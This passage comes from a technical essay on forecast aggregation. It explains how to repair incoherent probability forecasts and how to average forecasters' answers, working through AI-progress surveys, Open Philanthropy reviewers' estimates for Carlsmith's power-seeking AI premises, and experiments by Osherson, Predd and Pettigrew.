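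For the three AI scenarios, minimizing squared distance means removing 20 percentage points in total, or 6.7 from each. That would take rapid progress to an impossible −1.7%, so it stops at 0%, and the other two scenarios lose 7.5 points each to cover the remaining 15. Rescaling is simpler because it divides every probability by 1.20. The log-odds version multiplies each scenario's odds by the same factor, found by trial and error, to make the total 100%. The factor is about 0.523, which turns odds of 9 into 4.71, 0.333 into 0.174, and 0.0526 into 0.0275.

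| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 90% | 25% | 5% |
| Squared distance | 82.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Rescaling | 75% | 20.8% | 4.2% |
| Log-odds shift | 82.5% | 14.8% | 2.7% |

These rows would lead someone planning for rapid progress to very different conclusions. Squared distance treats a fall from 5% to 0% as no larger than a fall from 55% to 50%, so when the total is too high it can reduce a small probability to zero, even though the forecaster never called rapid progress impossible. Rescaling reduces every probability by a sixth, while the log-odds shift reduces the smallest one by almost half.

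The safest repair depends on the scoring rule. The next table gives the total penalty over the three scenarios. The log penalty is minus the log score, so lower is better in every column.

| | Brier, slow happens | Brier, moderate happens | Brier, rapid happens | Log, slow happens | Log, moderate happens | Log, rapid happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.075 | 1.375 | 1.775 | 0.44 | 3.74 | 5.59 |
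| Squared distance | 0.061 | 1.361 | 1.711 | 0.38 | 3.49 | infinite |
| Rescaling | 0.108 | 1.191 | 1.524 | 0.56 | 3.00 | 4.80 |
| Log-odds shift | 0.053 | 1.406 | 1.649 | 0.38 | 3.68 | 5.52 |

Squared distance improves on the original Brier score in every case, as the theorem guarantees, but its log penalty is infinite if progress is rapid. The log-odds shift improves the log penalty by 0.064 in every case, but its Brier score is slightly worse than the original if progress is moderate. Rescaling does worse than the original on both scores if progress is slow. It cuts the leading scenario from 90% to 75%, raising the chance that this scenario does not happen from 10% to 25%. Rescaling is guaranteed to improve on the original only under a little-used proper score, which penalizes a forecast of $q$ by $q - \ln q$ if the event happens and by $q$ if it does not.

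The log-odds shift therefore seems the better choice for rare catastrophes, since it never turns a small probability into zero. Rescaling also avoids this and is easier to do by hand, but it can make a confident forecast that was right less accurate.

The choice of method also matters when the probabilities add up to less than 100%. In Pettigrew's example, an epidemiologist puts the chance of a flu pandemic at 50% and the chance of no pandemic at 10%. Minimizing squared distance raises these to 70% and 30%, while rescaling gives 83% and 17%. With two outcomes, rescaling always produces the more extreme forecast when the total is below 100% and the less extreme one when it is above.

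In the AI Impacts survey, the median answers on the long-run effects of human-level AI added up to 75%, with 5% for "extremely bad". Minimizing squared distance adds 5 percentage points to each of the five outcomes, which raises "extremely bad" to 10%. Rescaling raises it to 6.7%, and the log-odds shift raises it to 7.0%. The mean answer for "extremely bad" was 9% and needed no adjustment. All three methods put "extremely good" between 13% and 15%, below its mean of 23%, because the medians don't reflect how optimistic the most optimistic researchers were.

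### An event and one that it implies

When one event implies another, the forecasts need adjusting only if the implying event has the higher probability. HLMI within 40 years has a probability of 50% and FAOL within 50 years has 10%, so the two must move towards each other until they are equal. Minimizing squared distance sets both to their mean, 30%. The log-odds version averages the log-odds, which turns odds of 1 and 1/9 into their geometric mean, 1/3, so both events get 25%. Minimizing the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence gives both events the geometric mean of the two probabilities, about 22%.

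The repaired forecasts are equal, which is a strong claim. If HLMI within 40 years implies FAOL within 50 years, and both have a 30% chance, then FAOL has no chance of arriving within 50 years unless HLMI arrives within 40. Probably nobody in the survey believed that. This happens because the nearest coherent forecast to an incoherent one is always on the edge of the coherent set, where some combination of events has a probability of exactly zero.

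The survey's extinction questions have the same difficulty. If every answer counts equally, minimizing squared distance moves both means, 16.2% for AI advances in general and 19.4% for loss of control, to 17.3%. That is a usable compromise for each event separately, but the difference between the two is no longer meaningful, because a difference of zero leaves no probability for a disaster in which people keep control of AI and misuse it.

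### Repairing many forecasts at once

Real panels answer overlapping sets of questions, and some members skip questions that they do not feel able to judge. Plain averaging can then produce contradictions even if every forecaster is coherent, because the average for each event comes from different people. Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed the coherent approximation principle for this situation. It chooses the coherent set of probabilities that is closest, in squared distance, to all the answers of all the forecasters. If forecaster $i$ gave event $E_{ij}$ the probability $\hat p_{ij}$, the problem is

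$$\min \sum_i \sum_j (p_{ij} - \hat p_{ij})^2 \quad \text{such that the } p_{ij} \text{ for all forecasters together are coherent}$$

The method gives each event a single repaired probability, even if several forecasters judged it, so it repairs and combines the forecasts in one step. If every forecaster is coherent and answers every question, the result is the plain average. With some distance measures, the result can depend on whether forecasts are repaired or averaged first, as discussed in the comparison of averaging rules.

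The principle also has a statistical justification, which Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues describe in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. Suppose one coherent set of probabilities underlies all the answers, and each answer adds independent noise from the same bell curve. The nearest coherent set is then the one that makes the observed answers most likely. This assumption about noise is doubtful for the causes of incoherence that psychologists have proposed. In Costello and Watts's model, for instance, errors pull every estimate towards 50%, so a low estimate needs more correction than one near 50%. Undoing that pull for the Olympiad questions would lower the 17% forecast for 2025 to 13.9%, while minimising squared distance lowers it to 14.9%.

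Solving the problem exactly is hard because there can be so many possible worlds. Ten yes-or-no events that can combine freely produce 1,024 worlds, and thirty produce more than a billion. Even checking whether forecasts are coherent is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If a forecaster gives every statement in a list of complicated statements a probability of 100%, the forecasts are coherent only if some world makes all the statements true, and finding out whether such a world exists is a classic hard problem in computer science.

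Osherson and Vardi's own algorithm searched for a solution by controlled random changes and took hours. Predd and colleagues used the fact that people mostly forecast simple events, such as "A and B", whose links involve only two or three events. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Put each event in small groups with the events it is directly linked to. A group might hold "A", "B" and "A and B".
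2. Move the forecasts in one group to the nearest coherent values and leave all other forecasts alone.
3. Do the same for the next group, starting from the values just changed.
4. Go through all the groups again, until the numbers stop moving.

Suppose three panels forecast the same milestone, one giving 50% by 2030, one 30% by 2035 and one 10% by 2040. A later deadline should have at least as high a probability as an earlier one, so we repair each pair of neighbouring deadlines in turn. Repairing 2030 and 2035 gives 40% for both, and repairing 2035 and 2040 then gives 25% for both. Since 2030 is still at 40%, another pass is needed. The second pass gives 32.5%, 28.75% and 28.75%, and the third gives 30.6%, 29.7% and 29.7%. With further passes, the probabilities converge to 30% for all three dates, which is the exact nearest coherent set.

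Predd and colleagues proved that a pass of their algorithm never makes the total Brier score worse, whichever events occur, so someone who stops early still has forecasts that score at least as well as the originals. But the algorithm enforces coherence only within each group. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three companies a 50% chance of being the first to build a system, and correctly gives 0% to any two of them both being first. A group containing two companies' forecasts and the forecast that both are first is coherent, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%. The three companies' forecasts add up to 150%, but the algorithm changes nothing unless someone adds a group containing all three. With larger groups, the algorithm catches more contradictions but takes longer to repair each group.

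### What repair did in experiments

Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001), in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, asked college students to estimate the probabilities of simple and complex weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, but each set was close to a coherent one, and the coherent sets were reliably more accurate by Brier score.

Predd and colleagues tested their algorithm on five older sets of forecasts with known outcomes. The 160 forecasters were business students judging stocks, students judging economic indicators, basketball fans judging two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners judging local house prices and pollution. Each gave probabilities for 34 randomly selected events, ten basic and 24 combinations such as "A and B" or "A or not B". The table gives the average Brier score before repair, after repairing each person's forecasts separately,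 after plain averaging across people, and after the algorithm repaired and combined everyone's forecasts.

| Panel | People | Original | Each person repaired | Plain average | Repaired and combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, one game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, another game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
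| Houston homeowners | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's forecasts separately lowered the Brier score by 9% to 19%. The dominance theorem guarantees an improvement, but not one of this size. Repairing and combining everyone's forecasts also beat the plain average in all five panels, by 3% to 14%. But even after repair, the business students and homeowners scored worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Combining the stock forecasts brought their score to 0.245, barely better than always answering 50%.

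Repair has to improve the Brier score, so a measure without that guarantee is a more demanding test. Predd and colleagues also calculated the slope, which is the average probability given to events that happened minus the average given to events that did not. Repairing each person's answers raised the slope in all five panels, from 0.064 to 0.109 for stocks and from 0.129 to 0.210 for the homeowners. The repaired answers therefore better separated events that happened from those that did not. Compared with individual repair, combining everyone's answers raised the slope for stocks but lowered it in the other four panels.

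A likely reason for the gains is that the combinations repeat the basic questions. Someone who judges ten events and then 24 combinations of them has in effect judged each event several times, and the repair averages out some of the noise in her answers. AI surveys rarely include so many linked questions. Grace and colleagues asked only a random part of their sample most questions, and the probabilities for LEAP's scenarios already add up to 100%. We should therefore expect smaller gains from repairing AI forecasts, though these experiments did not test forecasts about AI or about anything decades away.

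The algorithm's speed matters for large question sets. On a computer of the time, it took about ten seconds for the 1,598 stock forecasts, while the older method took several hours. In every panel, the scores stopped changing within ten passes. The fast algorithm was almost as accurate as exact optimization, with Brier scores of 0.273 and 0.272 respectively on the business students' individually repaired answers. A later journal article, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, presents the method as a way to let experts choose which events to judge, and reports similar gains.

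Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Improving aggregated forecasts of probability*, used a much larger dataset of nearly half a million estimates that about 16,000 people made about events connected to the 2008 US presidential election. They extended the coherent approximation principle by letting the analyst impose fixed constraints on the repaired probabilities and by correcting for psychological bias in the answers. Both additions made the combined forecasts more accurate than the principle alone. This supports the suspicion that the nearest coherent set is not the best one when the errors are biased in a known direction.

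### Where repair goes wrong

Repair enforces whatever logical links the analyst puts in, including false ones. The dominance theorem guarantees a better score only in the worlds the analyst has allowed. For HLMI and FAOL, she has ruled out a future in which machines can do every task but not every occupation. If that happens, the original forecasts of 50% and 10% have a total Brier score of 0.26, while the repaired forecasts of 30% and 30% have a worse 0.58. In the three worlds she allowed, the repair improves the total by at least 0.08.

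The Dutch book fails in the same future, because the person who bought the HLMI ticket for 50 cents and sold the FAOL ticket for 10 cents makes a profit of 60 cents. Connacher Murphy's view that people can reasonably dispute the link is therefore an argument against repairing these two forecasts, at least until someone has asked the same people both questions. By contrast, the rule that a milestone reached by 2035 has also been reached by 2040 is safe to apply if both questions define the milestone the same way and use the same judge.

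Repair also spreads errors from careless answers to good ones. Dan Mayland gave 2%, 40% and 80% for AI help on a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. If a forecaster with the same beliefs typed 8% for 2040 instead of 80%, minimizing squared distance would change both the 2030 and 2040 forecasts to 24%. This would move the 2040 forecast closer to the intended 80%, but it would also lower a considered forecast of 40%. Asking the forecaster again would have fixed the error and left the 40% alone. If the forecaster had instead typed 4% for 2030, the answers of 2%, 4% and 80% would be coherent, so the repair would miss the mistake.

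In a panel, one person's slip can change the forecast for everyone. Predd and colleagues illustrate incoherence with three imaginary judges who forecast an event p, an event q, and both together:

| | Alice | Bob | Chris | Plain average | Repaired and combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 75% | 60% | 95% | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| q | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 18.3% |
| p and q | 10% | 10% | 60% | 26.7% | 18.3% |

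Chris considers q impossible but gives "p and q" a 60% chance. In the plain average, this answer distorts only the "p and q" row, raising it to 26.7%. The repair lowers that figure but raises q from a reasonable 10% to about 18%, even though all three judges had given q 20% or less. Chris's one answer causes that increase, because if he had answered 0% for "p and q", the panel would have been coherent, with averages of 10% for q and 6.7% for "p and q".

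Squared distance makes this worse because it gives large disagreements a lot of influence. The basic coherent approximation principle also weights all judges equally, while *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* proposes weighting them differently because their credibility differs. Weighting can limit a careless judge's effect on the panel, but it doesn't show whether Chris's mistake was the 60% or the 0%. If he also meant 60% for q but left the box at zero, the repaired 18.3% is too low, and the only way to find out is to ask him.

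## Averaging rules, and whether to repair before or after averaging

Repair removes the contradictions in one person's forecasts, but people with coherent forecasts still disagree with one another. *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, which Joe Carlsmith wrote while at the foundation Open Philanthropy, puts the chance that AI systems will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked twelve people to review his argument, and ten of them gave an exact probability of their own: 0.00002%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 2%, 2%, 3.5%, 9%, 12%, 30% and 65%. The arithmetic mean of the ten is 12.4%, the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.5%, and the median is 2.75%.

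### Three averages of ten forecasts

For $n$ forecasters with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the arithmetic average is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The log-odds average takes the mean of the logarithms of the odds and turns it back into a probability:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad p = \frac{e^L}{1+e^L}$$

The median is the middle probability when $n$ is odd. When $n$ is even, it is the midpoint between the middle two:

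$$\text{median} = \begin{cases} p_{((n+1)/2)} & n \text{ odd} \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_{(n/2)} + p_{(n/2+1)}\right) & n \text{ even} \end{cases}$$

where $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(n)}$ are the probabilities in order. The next table applies all three to the reviewers.

| | Arithmetic average | Log-odds average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten reviewers | 12.4% | 1.5% | 2.75% |
| Without the lowest answer | 13.8% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
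| Without the highest answer | 6.6% | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The lowest answer, one in five million, has a log-odds of −15.4, while the other nine average −2.9. Including it cuts the log-odds average from 5.0% to 1.5%. If that reviewer had answered 0.1%, which most readers would also take to mean "almost certainly not", the log-odds average would have been 3.4%. If he had answered exactly zero, it would have been zero, whatever the other nine answered. The arithmetic average is almost the same whether he answers 0.1% or one in five million, but the single answer of 65% accounts for more than half of it.

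The log-odds average therefore relies on people being able to tell tiny probabilities apart. Answers on human extinction by 2100 differed 750,000-fold between two answer formats, which suggests that they cannot. An analyst can raise every answer below some floor, such as 0.1%, to that floor, but the result then depends on the floor she picks.

The median avoids this problem because it depends only on the middle answers. It would not change if the 65% became 99%. It can also include the other two reviewers, who gave only bounds, one above 77% and one below 0.001%. Neither average can include them without invented figures, but the median of all twelve is still 2.75%.

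### Coherent forecasters with an incoherent average

Suppose three coherent forecasters divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Forecaster C | 30% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Arithmetic average | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Log-odds average | 29.3% | 29.3% | 29.3% | 88% |
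| Median | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% |

Only the arithmetic average keeps the total at 100%, because adding up the scenarios and averaging across people can be done in either order. The other two rules average each scenario as a separate yes-or-no question, so the results may not add up to 100%.

Real panels show the same pattern. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely each scenario was to be the one that a panel of experts would most often pick as the best match for the world at the end of 2030. The median probabilities add up to 98.3% for economists, 95% for AI experts, 96.5% for superforecasters and 94% for the public, while the means add up to 100% in every group, apart from rounding.

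Rescaling the medians hardly brings them closer to the means. It raises the economists' median for rapid progress from 10% to 10.2%, but their mean is 14%. As with the AI Impacts answers on long-run effects, the median does not depend on how high the highest answers are. For someone planning for rapid progress, the choice between mean and median therefore matters more than the 1.7 points missing from the medians' total.

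The log-odds average and the median still give an event and its opposite a total of 100%, so their totals can go wrong only when there are three or more outcomes. If every forecaster gives one event at least as high a probability as another, all three averaging rules keep that order. So averaging coherent forecasts for 2030, 2035 and 2040 never makes an event less likely by a later deadline than by an earlier one. Averaging the forecasters' dates instead of their probabilities gives a different curve.

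### What each rule preserves

An analyst can make the log-odds average add up to 100% by building the total into the rule. Geometric pooling multiplies the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, takes the $n$th root, and divides by the total over all outcomes:

$$P(X_j) = \frac{\prod_k c_k(X_j)^{1/n}}{\sum_i \prod_k c_k(X_i)^{1/n}}$$

where $c_k(X_j)$ is forecaster $k$'s probability for outcome $X_j$. With two outcomes it gives exactly the log-odds average. With three or more, the answer depends on how the question divides up the future. In the table above, geometric pooling gives slow progress 33.3%. If the analyst first merges moderate and rapid progress into "not slow", the same rule gives slow progress 29.3%.

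Geometric pooling can change a probability on which the forecasters agree. Pettigrew gives an example about the date of a flu pandemic, but the numbers would serve equally well for an AI milestone. Carmen gives 20% to the first year, 30% to the second and 50% to neither, while Donal gives 60%, 30% and 10%. Geometric pooling gives the second year 34.5%, although both forecasters gave it 30%. Because they disagree about the other two outcomes, the geometric means sum to less than 100%, and dividing by that sum raises the second year's probability. The arithmetic average leaves it at 30%.

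The arithmetic average always survives merging, and in the early 1980s Kevin McConway and Carl Wagner showed that this makes it almost unique. As Pettigrew reports their result, it is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- If every forecaster is coherent, so is the combined forecast.
- The combined probability of an event depends only on the forecasters' probabilities for that event, by the same formula for every event.
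- If all the forecasters agree, the combined forecast is what they agree on.

Here, "arithmetic average" includes weighted averages that use the same weights for every event. The log-odds average and the median meet the last two conditions but fail the first. Geometric pooling fails the second.

Geometric pooling has an advantage when new evidence arrives. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance by 2030 and another gives it 80%. A new test result then appears, which both consider four times as likely if the milestone is coming by 2030 as if it is not. Each should multiply her odds by four, which moves the first from 0.25 to 1, or 50%, and the second from 4 to 16, or 94%.

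The log-odds average of the new forecasts is 80%. Averaging the old forecasts the same way gives 50%, and multiplying those odds by four also gives 80%, so the order makes no difference. With the arithmetic average, the order matters, because averaging the new forecasts gives 72% but updating the old average gives 80%. Statisticians call a pooling rule externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference, a property that Christian Genest and James Zidek discuss in their 1986 survey. Two analysts who use the arithmetic average can reach different numbers from the same panel and the same news if one averages before updating and the other after.

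The gap disappears if the analyst also changes the weights. Suppose the test result had an 80% chance if the milestone was coming and 20% if not. The first forecaster would then have given the test result a 32% chance, and the second 68%. Weighting their new forecasts by 32% and 68% gives exactly 80%. The arithmetic average is thus consistent with new evidence as long as forecasters who thought the evidence more likely gain weight. This seems reasonable, but it requires knowing how likely each forecaster thought the evidence was. The example also assumes that both forecasters interpret the test result in the same way, and AI forecasters often disagree about how to interpret such results.

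No rule that uses more than one forecaster's opinion has all these properties. Only the arithmetic average meets McConway and Wagner's conditions, and with fixed weights it usually fails the test of shared evidence. Giving one forecaster all the weight passes every test but ignores everyone else's opinion.

| | Arithmetic average | Log-odds average or geometric pooling | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
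| Scenarios add up to 100% | Yes | Only with geometric pooling | No |
| Merging scenarios leaves the others unchanged | Yes | Not with geometric pooling | Yes, but the merged total may not match its parts |
| Updating before or after averaging gives the same result | Only if the weights change too | Yes | Yes for a yes-or-no event and an odd number of people |
| One answer near zero can pull the result to zero | No | Yes | No |

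Pettigrew adds an accuracy argument for the arithmetic average. If coherent forecasters combine their numbers by anything other than a weighted arithmetic average, there is some alternative that all of them expect to score better. Carmen and Donal would both object to 34.5% for the second year for this reason.

However, this argument has little force for a single yes-or-no question, because any number between the lowest and highest forecasts, including the log-odds average, is a weighted arithmetic average for some choice of weights. The argument also assumes that a good combined forecast must be acceptable to each panel member, judged by her own beliefs. A planner might care only about accuracy. If panel members hold different evidence, the best forecast can be more extreme than any of theirs, which is the reason for extremizing.

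### Repairing first or averaging first

When forecasters disagree and are also incoherent, an analyst can repair each person's forecasts and then average them, or average first and then repair the result. Pettigrew pairs Amira, the epidemiologist who gave a flu pandemic 50% and no pandemic 10%, with Benito, who gives them 20% and 60%. The table shows the final probability of a pandemic when Amira's forecasts are weighted 40% and Benito's 60%.

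| Averaging rule | Repair | Repair first | Average first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Squared distance | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Arithmetic | Rescaling | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| Geometric pooling | Rescaling | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| Geometric pooling | Squared distance | 45.8% | 49.6% |

Repairing before averaging gives the same result as repairing after when arithmetic averaging is paired with squared-distance repair, or geometric pooling with rescaling. Squared-distance repair shifts each person's forecasts, and the average of those shifts is the shift that the averaged forecast needs. Geometric pooling combines people's rescaling factors into one common factor, which cancels in the final division by the total.

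With the mismatched pairs, the order matters because a repair can change how much influence a person has. Amira's probabilities add up to only 60%, so rescaling them before averaging raises her 50% to 83%. If the analyst averages first, her low total gives her less influence on the result.

Additive Bregman divergences are the distances that correspond to proper scoring rules. Pettigrew proves that, among them, only squared distance gives the same result whether forecasts are repaired before or after arithmetic averaging, and only the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence, which repairs forecasts by rescaling them, does so for geometric pooling.

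He also extends Osherson and Vardi's coherent approximation principle, which repairs and averages in a single step, to other distances and to unequal weights:

$$\min_{q \text{ coherent}} \; \sum_k \alpha_k\, D(q, c_k)$$

where $q$ is the combined forecast, $\alpha_k$ is the weight of forecaster $k$ and $D$ is the distance. With weights of 40% for Amira and 60% for Benito, squared distance gives the pandemic 46.0% and the generalized Kullback-Leibler divergence gives it 49.6%. Adding up the distances is essential. If the analyst multiplies them together instead, then for coherent forecasters the method simply picks one member of the panel, because her distance from herself is zero and makes the whole product zero.

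The direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence also matters, because the divergence from $q$ to $c$ differs from the one from $c$ to $q$. Reversing it in the formula above amounts to taking the arithmetic average and then rescaling, which gives 44.4% in the example. Pettigrew prefers the direction in the formula because only that one guarantees that repairing an incoherent forecaster improves her accuracy.

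Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, found a similar split for the log-odds version of the distance. If several people forecast the same event, minimizing this distance yields the log-odds average, and minimizing its reverse yields the arithmetic average. They justify the reversed version by assuming that each forecaster has watched her own independent trials of an event and reports the share in which it happened. If one forecaster saw it once in ten trials and another saw it nine times in ten, they report 10% and 90%. The best estimate from all twenty trials is 50%, the arithmetic average. If the forecasters had seen different numbers of trials, those numbers would become weights in the average. This assumption rarely holds for AI forecasters, who mostly see the same public results and interpret them differently.

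Pettigrew argues for using a matched pair because an analyst who gets different answers from two equally sensible orders cannot justify acting on either. One reply is that the cause of the incoherence might favour one order. If a forecaster contradicts herself because she judged each scenario separately, perhaps the analyst should also treat the scenarios separately for as long as possible, and so average first. Pettigrew rejects this because judging the scenarios separately caused the mistake.

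Repairing forecasts before averaging them requires each person's answers to all the linked questions, which AI surveys often lack. Nobody in the AI Impacts survey answered both the HLMI and the FAOL question, so an analyst can only average first. When the same people do answer all the linked questions, asking them to revise inconsistent forecasts is better than repairing the forecasts mathematically. Karger and colleagues checked each participant's forecasts for consistency, wrote to those whose answers failed, and let them revise. When people did not reply, the team removed forecasts that failed certain checks and kept those that failed others. The revisions changed the combined forecasts only slightly.

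Even for a matched pair such as squared distance and the arithmetic average, the order of repair and averaging can matter when a repair would push a probability below zero. For example, the forecaster who gave slow, moderate and rapid progress 90%, 25% and 5% might be averaged with someone who gives them 20%, 50% and 30%. Repairing her forecasts first sets her probability of rapid progress to 0%, and the combined probability of rapid progress is 15.0%. Averaging first gives 14.2%, because the averaged probability is far enough above zero to take the full correction.

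When questions overlap, geometric pooling can give different answers depending on how it is done. If Carmen and Donal also forecast "in either of the two years", pooling the three separate outcomes and adding gives that event 74.3%, while minimizing the distance over all four forecasts at once gives 72.8%. The arithmetic average gives 70% both ways, which Pettigrew counts as a reason to prefer it and squared distance. This matters somewhat in practice because AI panels often ask overlapping questions, such as one about a catastrophe from AI and one about a catastrophe from any cause. However, squared distance still tends to turn small probabilities into zero.

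### Chains of conditions

Many AI forecasts come in stages, each conditional on the ones before. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the stages, and averaging can go wrong there even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people forecast whether a company will build a certain system, and whether it will release the system if it builds it:

| | Build | Release, if built | Both |
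|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Forecaster C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Arithmetic average | 50% | 50% | 14.3% |
| Log-odds average | 50% | 50% | 12.9% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

An analyst who averages each column and then multiplies gets 50% × 50% = 25% under all three rules. But two of the three forecasters put the chance of both at only 9%, and none puts it above 25%. Averaging the last column instead gives a figure closer to what most of the forecasters believe.

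The arithmetic average of the first and last columns implies a conditional probability of 14.3 / 50 = 28.7% for release, well below the 50% in the table. The general formula is

$$P(B \text{ given } A) = \frac{\sum_i p_i(A)\, p_i(B \text{ given } A)}{\sum_i p_i(A)}$$

so people who consider the first stage likely have more say about the second. This is reasonable, because if the company does build the system, forecaster A will have been more nearly right than forecaster B, and A doubts that it will release it.

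By contrast, geometric pooling over the three possible outcomes (not built, built but not released, released) keeps the conditional probability of release at 50% but lowers the probability of building from 50% to 41.6%, so the probability of both is 20.8%. This happens because building covers two of the outcomes, and geometric pooling can give different results depending on whether outcomes are combined before or after pooling.

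Carlsmith's argument is a chain of six premises: (1) by 2070 it becomes possible to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and match top humans at important tasks; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that are still attractive to use; (4) some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage; (5) they then disempower nearly all humans; and (6) this is an existential catastrophe.

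In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports how likely superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment thought each premise was. The table compares their May 2023 medians with his own figures and with the medians of the nine Open Philanthropy reviewers who gave an exact number for every premise.

| Premise, given the ones before | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Nine reviewers |
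|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 65% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 63% |
| Nearly all humans lose power | 40% | 5% | 50% |
| An existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 90% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| Stated overall probability (median for groups) | 5% | 1% | 3.5% |

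For the superforecasters, the product of the medians is one fifth of their median overall probability, while for the reviewers it is almost three times theirs. The reviewers' gap resembles the one in the building example, because they doubted different premises. Two gave a chance of 30% or less to such systems by 2070, another gave 0.1% to safe versions being much harder to build, and another gave 10% to the trillion dollars of damage. Taking the median of each premise discards these low answers, although most reviewers doubted at least one premise. Multiplying each reviewer's six numbers and then taking the median gives 3.5%, which matches their stated figure.

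Arithmetic averages err in the opposite direction for the same nine people. The product of the six average probabilities is 5.6%, while the average of the nine products is 11.2%. The most worried reviewers gave high probabilities to nearly every premise, and their high products raise that second average.

The superforecasters' gap could also come from taking medians. Suppose three people give two stages probabilities of (90%, 30%), (30%, 90%) and (30%, 30%), and each person's overall probability equals the product of their own two. The stage medians multiply to 9%, but the median overall probability is 27%. Alternatively, individual superforecasters may have given overall probabilities higher than the products of their own premises. The group medians can't distinguish these explanations, but comparing each person's product with their overall answer would.

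Critics of multi-step estimates call the second possibility the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters may judge a later premise without assuming that all the earlier ones are true, or may avoid probabilities close to 100%, and each probability that is slightly too low makes the product smaller. Someone who gives 80% to each of six steps towards catastrophe ends up with a 26% chance of catastrophe. If she instead lists six things that must all go right to avoid catastrophe and gives each 80%, she ends up with 74%. For this reason, Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether their product differed from the probability they would have given directly.

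Eight of the nine reviewers stated an overall probability close to the product of their premise probabilities, so most of them probably calculated it by multiplying. The ninth, who had raised the fallacy as an objection, stated 65%, although his premise probabilities multiply to 44%. Both figures can be right, because an AI catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, and the product covers only catastrophes in which all six are true.

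Carlsmith accepts in his draft report that the multiple-stage fallacy is a real concern, but replies that refusing to split a claim into parts can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. He added an appendix that states the argument with fewer premises, and in both positive and negative forms. The most useful safeguard seems to be asking for the overall probability as well as the probability of each stage, as the superforecaster survey did, because people can then recheck their estimates where the two differ.

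### Scenario forecasts and the overall figure

Karger and colleagues' survey allows a similar check on conditional forecasts. Participants forecast US economic growth and labor force participation (the share of adults who work or look for work) under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and without assuming any scenario. If the medians behaved like one coherent person's expectations, the unconditional forecast would be close to the average of the three conditional ones, weighted by the probability of each scenario. The table compares the two for 2050, using each group's mean scenario probabilities as weights.

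| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Growth, AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Growth, superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| Participation, economists | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| Participation, AI experts | 59.7% | 59.0% | 54.0% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
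| Participation, superforecasters | 59.1% | 58.0% | 54.6% | 58.1% | 58.2% |

The overall forecast always lies between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts, as coherence requires, but it is always closer to the slow-scenario forecast than the weighted average is. The gap between the overall forecast and the weighted average is small for economists and superforecasters. It is larger for AI experts, whose overall forecast for participation equals their forecast for slow progress, even though on average they gave the two faster scenarios a combined chance of 62%.

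This is weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks. Each participant gave a median forecast, and medians do not average exactly as expectations do. The median expert for one column may also be a different person from the median expert for the next. But the gap has the same direction in all six rows, which would also happen if people gave fast AI progress less weight in their overall forecasts than in their scenario probabilities. An analyst with the individual answers could calculate each participant's weighted average, compare it with her overall forecast, and only then combine the results across the group.

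## Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

All three averaging rules give a number between the lowest forecast and the highest, but the best forecast sometimes lies outside that range. Suppose three people have each found a different reason to expect a milestone by 2030, and each gives it 80%. Someone who knew all three reasons should be more confident than any of them. Extremizing allows for this by moving the pooled probability further from 50%:

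$$p^* = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

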